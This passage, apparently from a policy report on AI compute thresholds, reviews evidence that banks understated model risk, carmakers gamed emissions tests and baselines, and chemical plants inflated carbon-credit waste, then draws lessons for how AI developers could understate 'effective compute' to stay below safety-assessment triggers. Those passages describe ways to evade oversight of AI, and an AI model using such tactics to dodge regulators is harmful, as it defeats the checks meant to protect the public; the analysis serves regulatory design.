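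It is hard to say how much of this was understatement. The unit had begun work on the model before the breach because it believed the old one exaggerated its risk, and the formula error looks like an honest mistake. But the staff also knew the new model would end the breach, and were in a hurry to get it approved. If the error had doubled the measured risk, the traders would probably have found it within days. They had much less reason to look for an error that helped them. A developer's team might likewise be quick to investigate a surprisingly high efficiency figure but willing to accept a surprisingly low one.

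### Evidence from loans and trading desks

A single scandal says little about how banks usually behave. Three groups of researchers looked for a general pattern, using different kinds of data.

Behn and colleagues relied on Germany's gradual introduction of the new rules. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 applied to use internal models for loans. These mostly large banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. Between 2008 and 2012, the same bank therefore had some loans whose estimated default probability determined its capital and others whose estimate did not yet affect it. Banks had to report estimates for both.

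The estimates that affected capital averaged 1.8%, compared with 2.6% for the other loans. To check whether this gap came from differences between borrowers, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one of the loans had moved to the new system. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower for the same company in the same year.

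The gap between estimated and actual default rates was largest where it saved the most capital. Under the formula, a small reduction in the estimated probability of default lowers the capital requirement most for very safe borrowers. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Banks held €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, and would have needed €6.10 if they had used the actual default rate.

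Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised required capital for all the loans under internal models by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The increase might have been smaller with default rates from a longer period, since the years studied included a recession.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied almost 15,000 large US loans from 2010 to 2013, each made jointly by several banks from a sample of fifteen. Each bank reports its own estimate of the borrower's default probability, so Plosser and Santos could compare each estimate with the median for the group. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

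Banks with less capital reported less risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its risk estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower. Over a whole loan portfolio, estimates from banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third. The relationship was stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, where there is less public information to check a bank's estimate against.

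Begley and colleagues studied trading desks, using the public filings of 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. They collected the banks' VaR figures and the number of exceptions. An exception is a day on which a bank lost more than its reported VaR. At the 99% level, a bank should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, which is 1% of 63 trading days.

Banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter before 2007, when they were reporting more risk than they needed to, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The average for the whole sample was 0.54, which on its own would look like honest reporting. Exceptions were also more common when a bank was short of capital. After a fall of one standard deviation in its ratio of capital to assets, a bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, about twice the sample average. The effect was stronger at banks that traded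 heavily and after a bank's share price had done badly, when raising new capital would have been difficult. Sizova later gathered a larger set of such figures and also found that banks underreported their trading risk.

### Testing the innocent explanations

These banks could argue that their loans really were safer and that their models measured this better than the fixed weights did. Regulators had introduced internal models so that safe loans would need less capital, so a lower requirement is not suspicious in itself.

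Behn and colleagues could test whether the lower estimates reflected lower risk, because they knew which borrowers had defaulted. The loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often, at rates of 2.1% to 3.0% a year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. The models that supervisors had approved were somewhat better at distinguishing risky borrowers from safe ones, but a model can do this and still underestimate risk. For example, if a model estimates default rates of 0.5% and 1% for two groups whose real rates are 1% and 2%, it ranks the groups correctly, but both estimates are half the real rate.

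The recession does not explain the gap well either. Estimates based on past data tend to be too low in a downturn, but the same banks' estimates for their other loans were close to the actual default rate in 2008 and slightly too high after that. The estimates that affected capital were too low in all five years, including the recovery.

Reported risks may also be too low even if banks estimate honestly, because the bank with the lowest estimate tends to win the loan. Suppose three banks estimate a company's default probability at 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%, and the true figure is 1.0%. The bank that estimated 0.8% offers the cheapest loan and gets the business, so only its estimate enters the records. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out. Their main evidence that it isn't the full explanation is that banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, an average of 8.8% compared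 with 7.9%. This suggests that the banks knew about the risk when they set the price. The evidence is limited because the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment records and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

The underestimation was concentrated in new loans. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimated default risk barely changed. But estimates fell further below actual defaults for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues think banks may have left out unfavourable information that requires judgement, such as doubts about a company's managers. That would have been much harder for a supervisor to notice than a sudden cut to estimates across a whole portfolio.

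Plosser and Santos did not compare the estimates with later defaults, so they could not show which banks were right. A bank with below-median estimates might have had the best model in the group. But a better model does not explain why the same bank's estimates fell, relative to its peers', when its capital ratio was low. This pattern appeared within individual banks over time, so it is also hard to attribute to a bold or cautious culture. Lower estimates reduce risk-weighted assets and raise the capital ratio, which by itself should have made low estimates coincide with high capital ratios.

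The pattern remained among banks that had arranged the loan themselves. Those banks have other reasons to take part, so the pattern is less likely to come from banks with little capital joining only the loans they thought especially safe. Risk estimates from banks with little capital also explained less of the interest rates on their loans, as though the estimates had left out information that went into the price.

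Banks can disagree about a borrower's risk for legitimate reasons. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used similar data in *Banking on Disagreement* and traced differing estimates partly to incentives and partly to differences in banks' credit models and private information. Those differences can explain why estimates for the same borrower vary, but they don't readily explain why the low estimates come from banks that are short of capital.

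A trading desk whose losses exceed its VaR too often cannot defend the low figure by saying that its risk was truly lower. A desk that takes less risk should report a lower VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in 100. If they exceed it more often, the reported figure was too low for the risk the desk was taking.

Exceptions do not show why a bank's risk estimate was too low. A bank that was badly prepared for the crisis could have lost capital while its model failed, without intending to underreport. Begley and colleagues dealt with this by using a rule under which supervisors scrutinize a bank much more closely once it has had five exceptions in a year. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to be careful, which weakens once a fifth has brought the scrutiny. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks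 just below it. Their models were probably a little worse, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Together, these results are strong evidence that banks understate risk when it saves them capital, but weaker evidence of intent. Behn and colleagues stress that they are not describing fraud or explicit manipulation, and most of what they found could have come from many people making defensible choices that tended to lower estimated risk.

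### How supervisors responded

Supervisors expected some of this from the start. Since 1996 the Basel rules have included back-testing, which compares a bank's VaR with its actual losses and counts an exception for each day the loss is larger. A bank with up to four exceptions in a year is in the green zone, and its required capital is three times its VaR. The multiplier rises in the yellow zone, which starts at five exceptions, and reaches four in the red zone, which starts at ten.

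The penalty is fairly mild. Suppose a desk's true ten-day VaR is $100 million, which requires $300 million of capital, but it reports $80 million and holds $240 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about eight exceptions a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75 and the requirement to $300 million. The desk holds $60 million too little capital until the exceptions accumulate, and afterwards it needs only as much as if it had reported accurately. A desk that reported half its true VaR would have about 31 exceptions and the maximum multiplier of four, but would still need only $200 million. Back-testing therefore deters large understatements mainly because a supervisor can reject the model.

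Delay also helps the bank. As Begley and colleagues point out, a bank that is short of capital during a crisis may gladly accept a higher requirement a year later, when capital is easier to raise. Accurate figures matter most during the crisis, which may be over by then.

Supervisors also have to approve each model before a bank can use it. In Germany, a bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years, and then check it every year against actual defaults. The approved models still produced estimates that were too low. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors examined the models one at a time, and each model had too few defaults to prove a bias that was obvious when Behn and colleagues pooled the data from all the banks. The supervisors also did not see the interest rates.

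A supervisor can give several banks the same list of hypothetical loans or trades, called a common test portfolio, and compare their risk estimates. Plosser and Santos cite a 2012 exercise by Britain's financial regulator that found that banks' estimates differed for identical loans. This method is good at finding a bank whose estimates differ from the others', but it cannot detect a bias that all the banks share. Plosser and Santos also warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect the others to report. Banks also know they are being tested, and could treat the hypothetical loans more cautiously than their own.

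An independent benchmark seems to discourage understatement even without a formal exercise. Behn and colleagues found smaller gaps for companies with a public credit rating, which a supervisor could compare with the bank's estimate. Very few of the German companies had one.

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee also limited how much a bank could gain from its own model. Under a rule called the output floor, a bank's self-calculated requirement may not fall below 72.5% of the standard formula's result. JD Supra's *Prudential Regulation in 2026* describes the rule as a more robust replacement for an earlier floor under Basel II.

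Suppose the standard formula gives a bank €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give €60 billion. The European Union introduced the floor in 2025 at 50% and is raising it in steps. Leaving aside some temporary exemptions, the bank's requirement at 8% would change like this:

| Year | Floor | Risk-weighted assets that count | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 55% | €60 billion | €4.8 billion |
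| 2027 | 60% | €60 billion | €4.8 billion |
| 2028 | 65% | €65 billion | €5.2 billion |
| 2029 | 70% | €70 billion | €5.6 billion |
| 2030 | 72.5% | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

In 2026 the floor has no effect on this bank. From 2030, its models can save it at most 27.5%, and it gains nothing from lowering its own figure any further below €72.5 billion. The floor's main advantage over the other checks is that the supervisor does not have to prove the models wrong.

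The floor still lets the bank understate its risk to some extent. If a neutral measurer would put its risk-weighted assets at €90 billion, the bank could report €75 billion and stay above the floor. If its loans are instead safe enough to justify €60 billion, the floor makes it hold capital for risk it does not have. The bank could then make riskier loans with higher returns, since these would not raise its capital requirement until its own figure passed the floor. This brings back part of the problem that internal models were meant to solve.

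Governments have moved at different speeds. The UK published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from 1 January 2027, with the new rules on internal models for market risk following a year later, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). The full UK floor will apply from 1 January 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. JD Supra reports that the UK postponed its start by a year to see more clearly what the United States would do.

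The US proposal of March 2026 has no general 72.5% floor. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that this is no precedent for weakening the EU floor. The US proposal would remove most internal models for credit and operational risk and keep them mainly for market risk, so the US would have much less need to limit the models' results. CEPS also considers the case for relaxing the EU floor weak, because the new rules add little to banks' overall capital requirements and it sees no evidence that such requirements have held back lending in the euro area.

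### What carries over to effective compute

A developer that measures its own K has an incentive to understate it, much as a bank with an internal model has an incentive to understate its risk, and the bank studies suggest where to look for understatement. The German banks' low estimates came mostly from new loans and from inputs that required judgement, while the approved models stayed in place. A developer could likewise lower its result through its choices about tuning, test data and timing without changing its published formula, so approving the formula in advance would not prevent understatement.

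Banks also understated their risk most when they had the most to gain. A developer gains nothing by understating a K that is far below its trigger, so years of accurate reports would be weak evidence that it would report accurately on a model with a true K of 4.2 that is due for release in the same month as a competitor's. An average over many models could look as reassuring as the banks' 0.54 exceptions per quarter did.

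Banks in the German study had their own money at stake when they set interest rates, so the rates showed how risky they believed the loans were. The closest equivalent for a developer is the efficiency gain it assumes when it plans its next training run.

Other parts of the banking evidence have no equivalent in AI. Plosser and Santos could compare banks because several of them had lent to the same borrower, whereas each AI developer measures its own models against its own older methods. A floor for AI thresholds would also need a standard formula for effective compute, and none has been agreed. If a bank puts the default probability at 1% for 10,000 unrelated loans and 150 default, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. A developer trains only a few frontier models a year, and three or four values of K are too few for a similar test.

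The biggest difference is that loan outcomes eventually show whether a bank's estimates were wrong. Borrowers repay or default regardless of what the bank estimated, and Germany's central bank can see which they did from the data it collects on large loans every quarter. No later event shows whether a K of 3.8 was right. If the model turned out to be dangerous, people would know that it should have had a full assessment, but K might still have been 3.8 and the threshold too high.

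An auditor could create the missing evidence by training a model with the old method, but this would be expensive. If a developer's new model used twice the baseline's compute and had a K of 4, the old method would need four times the baseline's compute to match it, which is twice what the new model used. Smaller training runs would cost less, but their results could be disputed because efficiency gains can change with scale. German supervisors got their evidence without extra cost whenever a borrower defaulted, and the estimates that determined banks' capital were still too low in every year from 2008 to 2012.

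## Carmakers' emissions tests and the baseline for European targets

As with bank loans, outsiders can compare the reported figures for cars with independent evidence, in this case how much fuel drivers buy. In Europe, carmakers influenced two of those figures: the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each new model, which were measured in a laboratory test, and the starting level from which the European Union (EU) calculated later cuts.

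Carmakers and AI developers have opposite incentives. A carmaker has to show enough improvement to meet a target, so it gains by exaggerating its progress, while a developer gains if its progress looks too small to reach a threshold. But both supply a number that determines their own obligations, so both can benefit from distorting it.

### The laboratory test

Until 2017, new car models in the EU went through the New European Driving Cycle, a test designed in the 1970s. A driver drove the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations while instruments measured the exhaust. Burning a litre of a given fuel releases a fixed amount of CO2, so the test gave both the car's emissions and its fuel consumption. Testers set the rollers to resist the wheels as a road would, based on how quickly a car slowed when it coasted down from high speed on a track.

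Outside facilities ran the tests, but the carmakers paid them, and the rules did not expressly forbid modifying a car beforehand. *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2016) reports that carmakers fitted special tyres and overinflated them, removed side mirrors and roof racks, taped over seams in the bodywork, and took out optional equipment to save weight. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023), a report from the European Commission's research centre, adds that a carmaker could use one car's result for similar cars that emitted up to 4% more.

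These adjustments compound, as Tarn's small choices did. Five changes that each cut measured emissions by 3% would together cut them by 14%.

Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on the CO2 test result, although it appeared on labels and in advertisements. In 2007 the EU announced a binding limit on the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars. It passed the law in 2009 and phased it in from 2012 to 2015. The limit was 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre (g/km) across the industry, falling to 95 g/km in 2020, with adjustments for the weight of each company's cars. If carmakers had changed nothing, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to the test result.

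### Fuel use on the road

Reynaert and Sallee compared the official figures with the fuel that drivers in the Netherlands actually used. Their data came from a company that issues fuel cards, mostly to people with company cars. At each fuel station visit, the card recorded the number plate and the amount of fuel, and the driver typed in the odometer reading. The company supplied records of 66 million visits between 2004 and 2015. Removing unreliable entries, such as those with missing or random odometer readings, left 24 million visits by about 266,000 drivers.

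They estimated consumption by dividing the fuel bought by the distance driven since the previous fill-up. A driver who buys 45 litres after 670 kilometres has used about 6.7 litres per 100 km. If the car's official laboratory rating is 5.0, its consumption on the road is 34% higher than the rating.

The gap between official and on-road fuel consumption was about 12% for models released around 2000. It began to widen at about the time the EU announced its limit, and reached almost 55% for 2014 models. The official rating fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for 2006 models to less than 4 for 2014 models. Consumption on the road fell much less, from 6.5 litres for 2008 models to 5.9 for 2014 models. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the reported improvement was false. Official emissions fell by 17 g/km between 2010 and 2014, but only about 6 g/km of that was real.

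Reynaert and Sallee tested several other explanations for the widening gap. It also widened between older and newer versions of the same model, which buyers switching to models that always had a large gap would not explain. Controlling for the month and year of driving made little difference, which suggests that worsening traffic was not the cause. The same rise appeared when they kept only cars in their first year on the road, so it did not come from wear in older cars. If people drove efficient cars less carefully because fuel costs them less, diesel cars, which use about 30% less energy, should have had a larger gap from the start, but they did not.

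People whose employers pay for their fuel may drive less economically than others. That could explain a high gap in this sample but not a rising one, unless company drivers changed their habits much more than everyone else. *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018), a report by the campaign group Transport & Environment, also shows a large rise in a wider set of European data, from a gap of 9% in 2000 to 42% in 2017.

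The timing is the best evidence that the regulation caused the gap to grow. Carmakers had used the same test for consumer labels for roughly a decade, including years of high fuel prices, and the gap had stayed fairly stable. Once fines and taxes depended on the result, the gap grew at all ten brands with the most data. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer's effective compute figures might likewise stop being accurate once a trigger depends on them.

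The law used a laboratory result to stand for emissions on the road, and carmakers found it cheaper to improve that result than to reduce road emissions. Reynaert and Sallee cannot say how much of the gap between the two came from preparing test cars and how much from technology that saves fuel on the road but saves more in the test. Both weaken the policy, but only preparing test cars misrepresents the car.

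### Who gained and who lost

Reynaert and Sallee conclude that car buyers were not the clear victims of exaggerated fuel economy, even though they paid for more fuel than the label indicated. They modelled the European car market using sales and prices from seven countries, then simulated what would happen in the Netherlands if all carmakers exaggerated fuel economy by 5%.

Without any regulation, buyers lose about €25 per household, because the labels lead some of them to choose the wrong car and carmakers charge more for cars that seem cheaper to run. When a rule requires every carmaker to cut emissions by 5%, buyers instead gain from cheating. Honest carmakers would have to change their prices to steer customers towards efficient models, which would make many buyers worse off. If carmakers cheat, buyers avoid those price changes and gain about €225 per household. They still lose about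 €17 by choosing the wrong cars, which leaves them roughly €208 better off than under honest compliance.

Carmakers gain too, with profits about 16% higher than if they had all complied honestly. Each company's own incentive to cheat is even stronger, because a carmaker that cheats while all the others are honest earns 38% more, and one that stays honest while all the others cheat earns 16% less.

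People harmed by climate change, including the car buyers themselves, are worse off. Emissions per car are almost 6% higher than they would be if carmakers complied honestly, which cancels the whole effect of the rule. Reynaert and Sallee value the difference between reported and real savings across Europe at more than $1.1 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, using a cost of $40 per tonne of CO2.

These welfare figures depend on a simulated market and are much less certain than the fuel records. The finding that buyers benefited is more robust, since it held over a wide range of assumptions in the published version of the study, *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021).

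In most markets, customers who feel cheated buy from someone else, which helps keep sellers honest. That check fails when customers share the savings from cheating. It may also be weak in AI, because a developer that avoids a safety assessment can release its model sooner or charge less for it, giving its customers little reason to object.

### Volkswagen's defeat devices

Taping over a car's seams exploits a loose rule, but Volkswagen falsified its test results outright. In September 2015 it admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software, known as a defeat device, that detected an official test and ran the emission controls fully only while the test lasted. The case concerned nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, rather than CO2.

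Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary American roads instead of in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned them to test three diesel cars with portable equipment. Two were Volkswagens, and one of these emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. The third was a BMW that mostly stayed within the limit, so the limit was achievable. US regulators then ran their own tests and refused to approve Volkswagen's next diesel models until the company explained the results.

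The researchers only needed to measure exhaust from Volkswagen's cars in conditions the company had not prepared for, without reading its software or finding a whistleblower.

### A starting level worth inflating

In 2017 the EU began to replace the old laboratory test with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure, which is longer, involves more demanding driving and gives carmakers less freedom to prepare the car. The new test gives higher readings for the same car, so the EU had to convert its targets.

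The 95 g/km target for 2020 still applied to results from the old test. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, did not have enough data from the new test to propose later targets in g/km, so it proposed percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline, including a 15% cut by 2025. That baseline would depend on cars' results in the new test.

A carmaker now benefited if the same car had a low result in the old test and a high result in the new one. *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans*, by the German research institute Oeko-Institut, had pointed this out in October 2017 and concluded that the Commission had unintentionally created a huge incentive for high starting values.

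The new test's rules also did not stop carmakers from overstating emissions. Carmakers had a history of reporting emissions that were too low, so the rules barred them from declaring a value below the one measured but set no upper limit.

Transport & Environment took evidence of inflated results to the Commission, which investigated and reported in an informal paper in July 2018. In data from about 100 approved vehicles, declared emissions were on average 4.5% higher than measured emissions, and up to 13% higher for some vehicles. The Commission also found that carmakers had set up the cars to emit more in the new test. Some cars began the test with a depleted battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to charge it. In others, the system that switches off the engine when the car stops was not working, or the driver changed gear at higher engine speeds. The Commission estimated that these practices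 raised the measured values by about another 5%.

An example in Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* puts the two together. A car that should measure 100 g/km measures 105 because of how the carmaker set it up, and the carmaker then declares about 110. The table shows how much the car would really have to improve, if the carmaker tested it honestly in the target year:

| Declared starting level | Target after a 15% cut | Real cut needed from 100 g/km |
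|---|---|---|
| 100 g/km | 85 g/km | 15% |
| 104.5 g/km | 88.8 g/km | 11.2% |
| 110 g/km | 93.5 g/km | 6.5% |

In general, if i is the inflation of the starting level and r is the required cut, then

real cut = 1 − (1 + i) × (1 − r)

With a required cut of 15%, inflating the starting level by 17.6% would remove the need for any improvement. Larger cuts are harder to avoid this way. If the required cut were 55%, inflating the starting level by 10% would still leave a real cut of 50.5%.

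Carmakers could make their targets easier to meet by inflating the baseline, and they knew years ahead that cars sold in 2020 would determine it. If they declared high emissions values for that year and accurate ones afterwards, the drop would look like progress. A carmaker that kept inflating its figures would gain nothing, because the inflation would count against it in the target year.

An AI developer could get a similar effect by overstating its baseline model's effective compute. If a new model's true K is 4.2 and the developer overstates the baseline by 10%, the measured K is 3.8, below a fourfold trigger.

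### Innocent margins and suspicions of collusion

Carmakers denied any trickery, and there is an honest reason to declare a high value. Authorities later check cars from the production line against the declared value, so declaring a little too much makes a carmaker less likely to fail. The rules even require a 1% margin when the carmaker runs only one test. That explains some of the 4.5% average, but not the testing of cars with a depleted battery.

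Transport & Environment suspected that carmakers had agreed to inflate their emissions results. It argued that no company would do so alone, because higher emissions put a car at a disadvantage where taxes depend on them. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the targets from 2025, whose baseline is an average across the industry. A carmaker with a tenth of the market that inflated its figures by 5% would raise the baseline by only about 0.5%.

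For 2021 to 2024, however, each carmaker's target depended on its own results, so each had a reason to inflate them even without an agreement. The margin also varied a lot between companies. Suarez and colleagues later found averages below 2% at Hyundai and Kia and above 6% at Seat and Ford's main European company. This doesn't look like a common policy, though it doesn't rule out an agreement among some of them.

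### How the EU corrected the baseline

In December 2018, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* required carmakers to report the measured value as well as the declared one for every new car registered in 2020, the reference year. It also tightened the test conditions. Fuel-saving technology had to be running in both the old and the new test, a car with an automatic gearbox had to use the same driving mode in both, and testers had to correct the result for any change in the battery's charge. If the authorities could not confirm that an earlier test had met these conditions, the carmaker generally had to repeat it.

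Under the regulation, if a carmaker missed the deadline for submitting data, the Commission would normally use the measured value of the lowest-emission version in that family of cars. Missing the deadline would therefore lower the starting level and make the later targets harder to meet.

In April 2019, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) made the measured values the basis for the targets from 2025. To convert the old 95 g/km target, the Commission multiplies it by the ratio between the two tests:

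starting level = 95 × (measured emissions in the new test / declared emissions in the old test)

Suarez and colleagues did this calculation with data on 11.4 million cars, almost 98% of those that should have counted. Average emissions were 123.4 g/km in the new test and 106.7 g/km in the old one, a ratio of 1.157. After weighting each group of carmakers by its sales in 2021, they got a starting level of 110.1 g/km. A 15% cut gives a target of 93.6 g/km for 2025.

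They also found that the declared values in 2020 were on average 4.8% above the measured ones. If the EU had used the declared values, the starting level would have been about 115.4 g/km and the 2025 target about 98.1 g/km. That target would have been only 10.9% below the measured level, so using the measured values instead preserved more than a quarter of the intended improvement.

It did not remove every opportunity. The targets for 2021 to 2024 still used the declared values, so a carmaker that declared too much in 2020 had an easier target for four years. The ratio also has the old test's result in the denominator, so a carmaker that made that result 2% too low would raise its starting level by about 2%, even if its new-test figure was accurate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) had already provided some protection against this through random tests, and it let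 the Commission raise a carmaker's average emissions if the carmaker had declared too little.

The average margin did not shrink after the correction, even though high declared values no longer affected the targets for 2025 onward. It was 4.5% in the Commission's small sample from 2018 and 4.8% across nearly all cars in 2020. Carmakers may have wanted easier targets for 2021 to 2024, or they may have kept a safety margin for production checks. A sharp fall in the margin in 2021 would point to the first explanation, but the comparison is difficult because carmakers had to report measured values for the whole fleet only in 2020.

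The Commission could fix the problem fairly easily because the approval documents already contained the measured values, so it did not have to estimate what an honest carmaker would have declared. Because the same rule applied to every company, it also did not have to prove that anyone had cheated.

### Measuring cars in use

The Volkswagen scandal sped up several other reforms. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission can now test vehicles itself, withdraw approvals, impose penalties and review the work of the national authorities that approve cars. The EU also introduced a road test that uses portable equipment, like that of the West Virginia researchers, to measure pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. A car whose emissions are low only on laboratory rollers would have trouble passing it.

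Rules adopted in 2018 extended the checks to cars already in use, as ICCT (2018) describes. A carmaker can prepare one car carefully for approval, but it has much less control over a car that a customer has driven for two years. Regulation 2019/631 also requires national authorities to verify the official CO2 values using cars in service.

In-service checks can show that a car does not match its laboratory result, but they cannot make the laboratory test more like real driving. Transport & Environment cites a forecast that the gap between laboratory and road results under the new test would be 23% in about 2021. Manipulation of the test would account for 10 percentage points of this, technology that works better in the test than on the road for 8, and equipment that testers switch off, such as air conditioning, for 5. If that is roughly right, more than half of the gap would remain even if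 every carmaker tested honestly.

The EU therefore also directly measures the gap between official and real-world values. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a device that records the fuel or electricity they use and the distance they travel. Carmakers and national governments collect the readings, and the Commission compares them with the official values, as the European Environment Agency explains.

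Readings from real driving are noisy because people drive differently. In Reynaert and Sallee's data, differences between car models explained 62% of the variation in fuel use, while differences between drivers of the same model explained only 10%. Most of the rest was variation between one driver's visits to the pump. With thousands of drivers per model, much of the noise averages out.

The Commission's first results cover cars registered in 2021. According to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*, petrol cars emitted 23.7% more on the road than in the new test, and diesel cars 18.1% more. These gaps are about half the 2017 gap under the old test, and close to the 23% forecast. But the gap shrank partly because the new test uses more realistic driving, so the fall does not show that manipulation has halved. A trend over several years would be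 more informative, since the growth of the gap under the old test revealed the carmakers' manipulation.

Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either electricity or fuel, emitted much more than their official values suggest. According to Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*, they emitted an average of 139.5 g/km on the road, only about 23% less than cars with ordinary engines. Their laboratory rating assumes that owners charge them often, but many do not. In 2020, the EU rewarded low ratings by counting each car rated below 50 g/km in the old test twice towards its maker's average.

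This error can occur without manipulation. The rule-makers put an optimistic assumption into the formula, and carmakers had good reason to sell more of the cars that benefited from it. An inspector checking that the test followed the rules would have found nothing wrong, but the first year of fuel-meter data revealed the problem.

Transport & Environment objected in 2018 that monitoring would not be enough without enforcement. Compliance with the targets still depends on laboratory values, so the Commission could see the gap between laboratory and real-world emissions widen without any carmaker exceeding its limit.

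## Factory pollution reports and carbon credits

Europe's car rules had weaknesses in the baseline, the test conditions and the choice of tester, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Pollution research comes closer to separating their effects, through studies of chemical plants whose income depended on a baseline, air monitors that run on a published schedule, and auditors who worked for the factories they inspected.

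### Plants that earned money from waste gas

Chemical plants that make HCFC-22, a gas used in air conditioners and in making plastics, also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, created a carbon market in which plants in developing countries could earn credits by destroying this waste. Each credit stood for one ton of carbon dioxide. Polluters in richer countries bought the credits to meet their obligations, so a credit for a reduction that had not happened let the buyer emit an extra ton.

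The market, known as the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), counted a ton of HFC-23 as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, report that 19 plants had earned 540 million credits by July 2015, about a third of all the credits in the market. A plant's credits depended on how much HCFC-22 it made and on its waste ratio, the tons of HFC-23 it produced per ton of HCFC-22:

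credits = 11,700 × tons of HCFC-22 × waste ratio

To discourage plants from making extra waste for money, the UN limited the HCFC-22 output and the waste ratio that a plant could count toward credits. A plant could count no more HCFC-22 than it had made in the year it produced the most between 2000 and 2004. Its waste ratio could be no higher than 3% or its lowest annual ratio from the same period, whichever was lower.

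Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tons of HCFC-22 a year and its limit is 3%. If its ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 is 3%, it destroys 300 tons of HFC-23 and earns 3.5 million credits. If its engineers reduce the ratio to 1.1%, it has only 110 tons to destroy and earns 1.3 million. At $10 a credit, running more cleanly would cost the plant about $22 million a year.

The rule assumed that without credits, a plant would have gone on producing waste at its old rate. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, tested this against the plants' monitoring reports and found that plants produced less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits from it. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request by the campaign group CDM Watch to change the rule, draws on his evaluation and gives the figures for individual plants.

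The most telling cases are a plant in China and one in Mexico that reached their production limits early and so could not earn credits during the whole of the next monitoring period, however much waste they produced. In that period, both plants' waste ratios were well below the limits they had exceeded while credits were available, and one plant's ratio fell to 1.1%.

Eleven of the 17 plants that had received credits kept their waste ratios at or just above their limits. Before the scheme, the ratios had varied much more at most plants. One Chinese plant made a steady 15 to 20 tons of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its production limit. It shut down in April 2008 and restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year.

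Two plants are a small sample, and other plants behaved differently. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*, which covers a UN technical panel's investigation, accepts the allegations about the two plants but does not extend them to all plants. The panel noted that a plant might stop after reaching its limit because it does its annual maintenance then. It also found that the rule did not prevent a plant from measuring the HFC-23 in its waste several times and choosing the most attractive value. A developer could similarly choose the most attractive of several reasonable estimates of K.

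Plants may also have influenced the baseline. Fourteen of the 19 had their highest output in the last year of the baseline period, which raised the amount they could later count. But demand for HCFC-22 was growing quickly, and the panel considered the evidence inconclusive.

The effect on the climate is also disputed. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 plants in China and Mexico and concluded that the plants' undeserved credits were nearly balanced by real reductions that earned no credits. For example, a plant that exceeded its production limit earned nothing for destroying the extra waste. This suggests that the scheme did little to raise total emissions from these plants. It does not rule out that they manipulated their waste ratios, and the calculation depends on estimates of what they would have emitted without the scheme. But *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement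 projects* (2015) found that in Russia, which had a different crediting scheme, every project that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another potent greenhouse gas, had increased its production of waste gas.

### A lower limit

Schneider and colleagues warned the UN in 2004 that income from credits would greatly affect the economics of making HCFC-22. The CDM's Executive Board suspended the rule in 2010, after CDM Watch's request and the panel's investigation. CDM Watch wanted the Board to lower the limit on the waste ratio from 3% to 0.2%. No plant had come close to a ratio that low, so none could have earned more by producing extra waste. Destroying the gas would still have been profitable, because it cost less than $0.10 per ton of carbon dioxide equivalent once a plant had the equipment.

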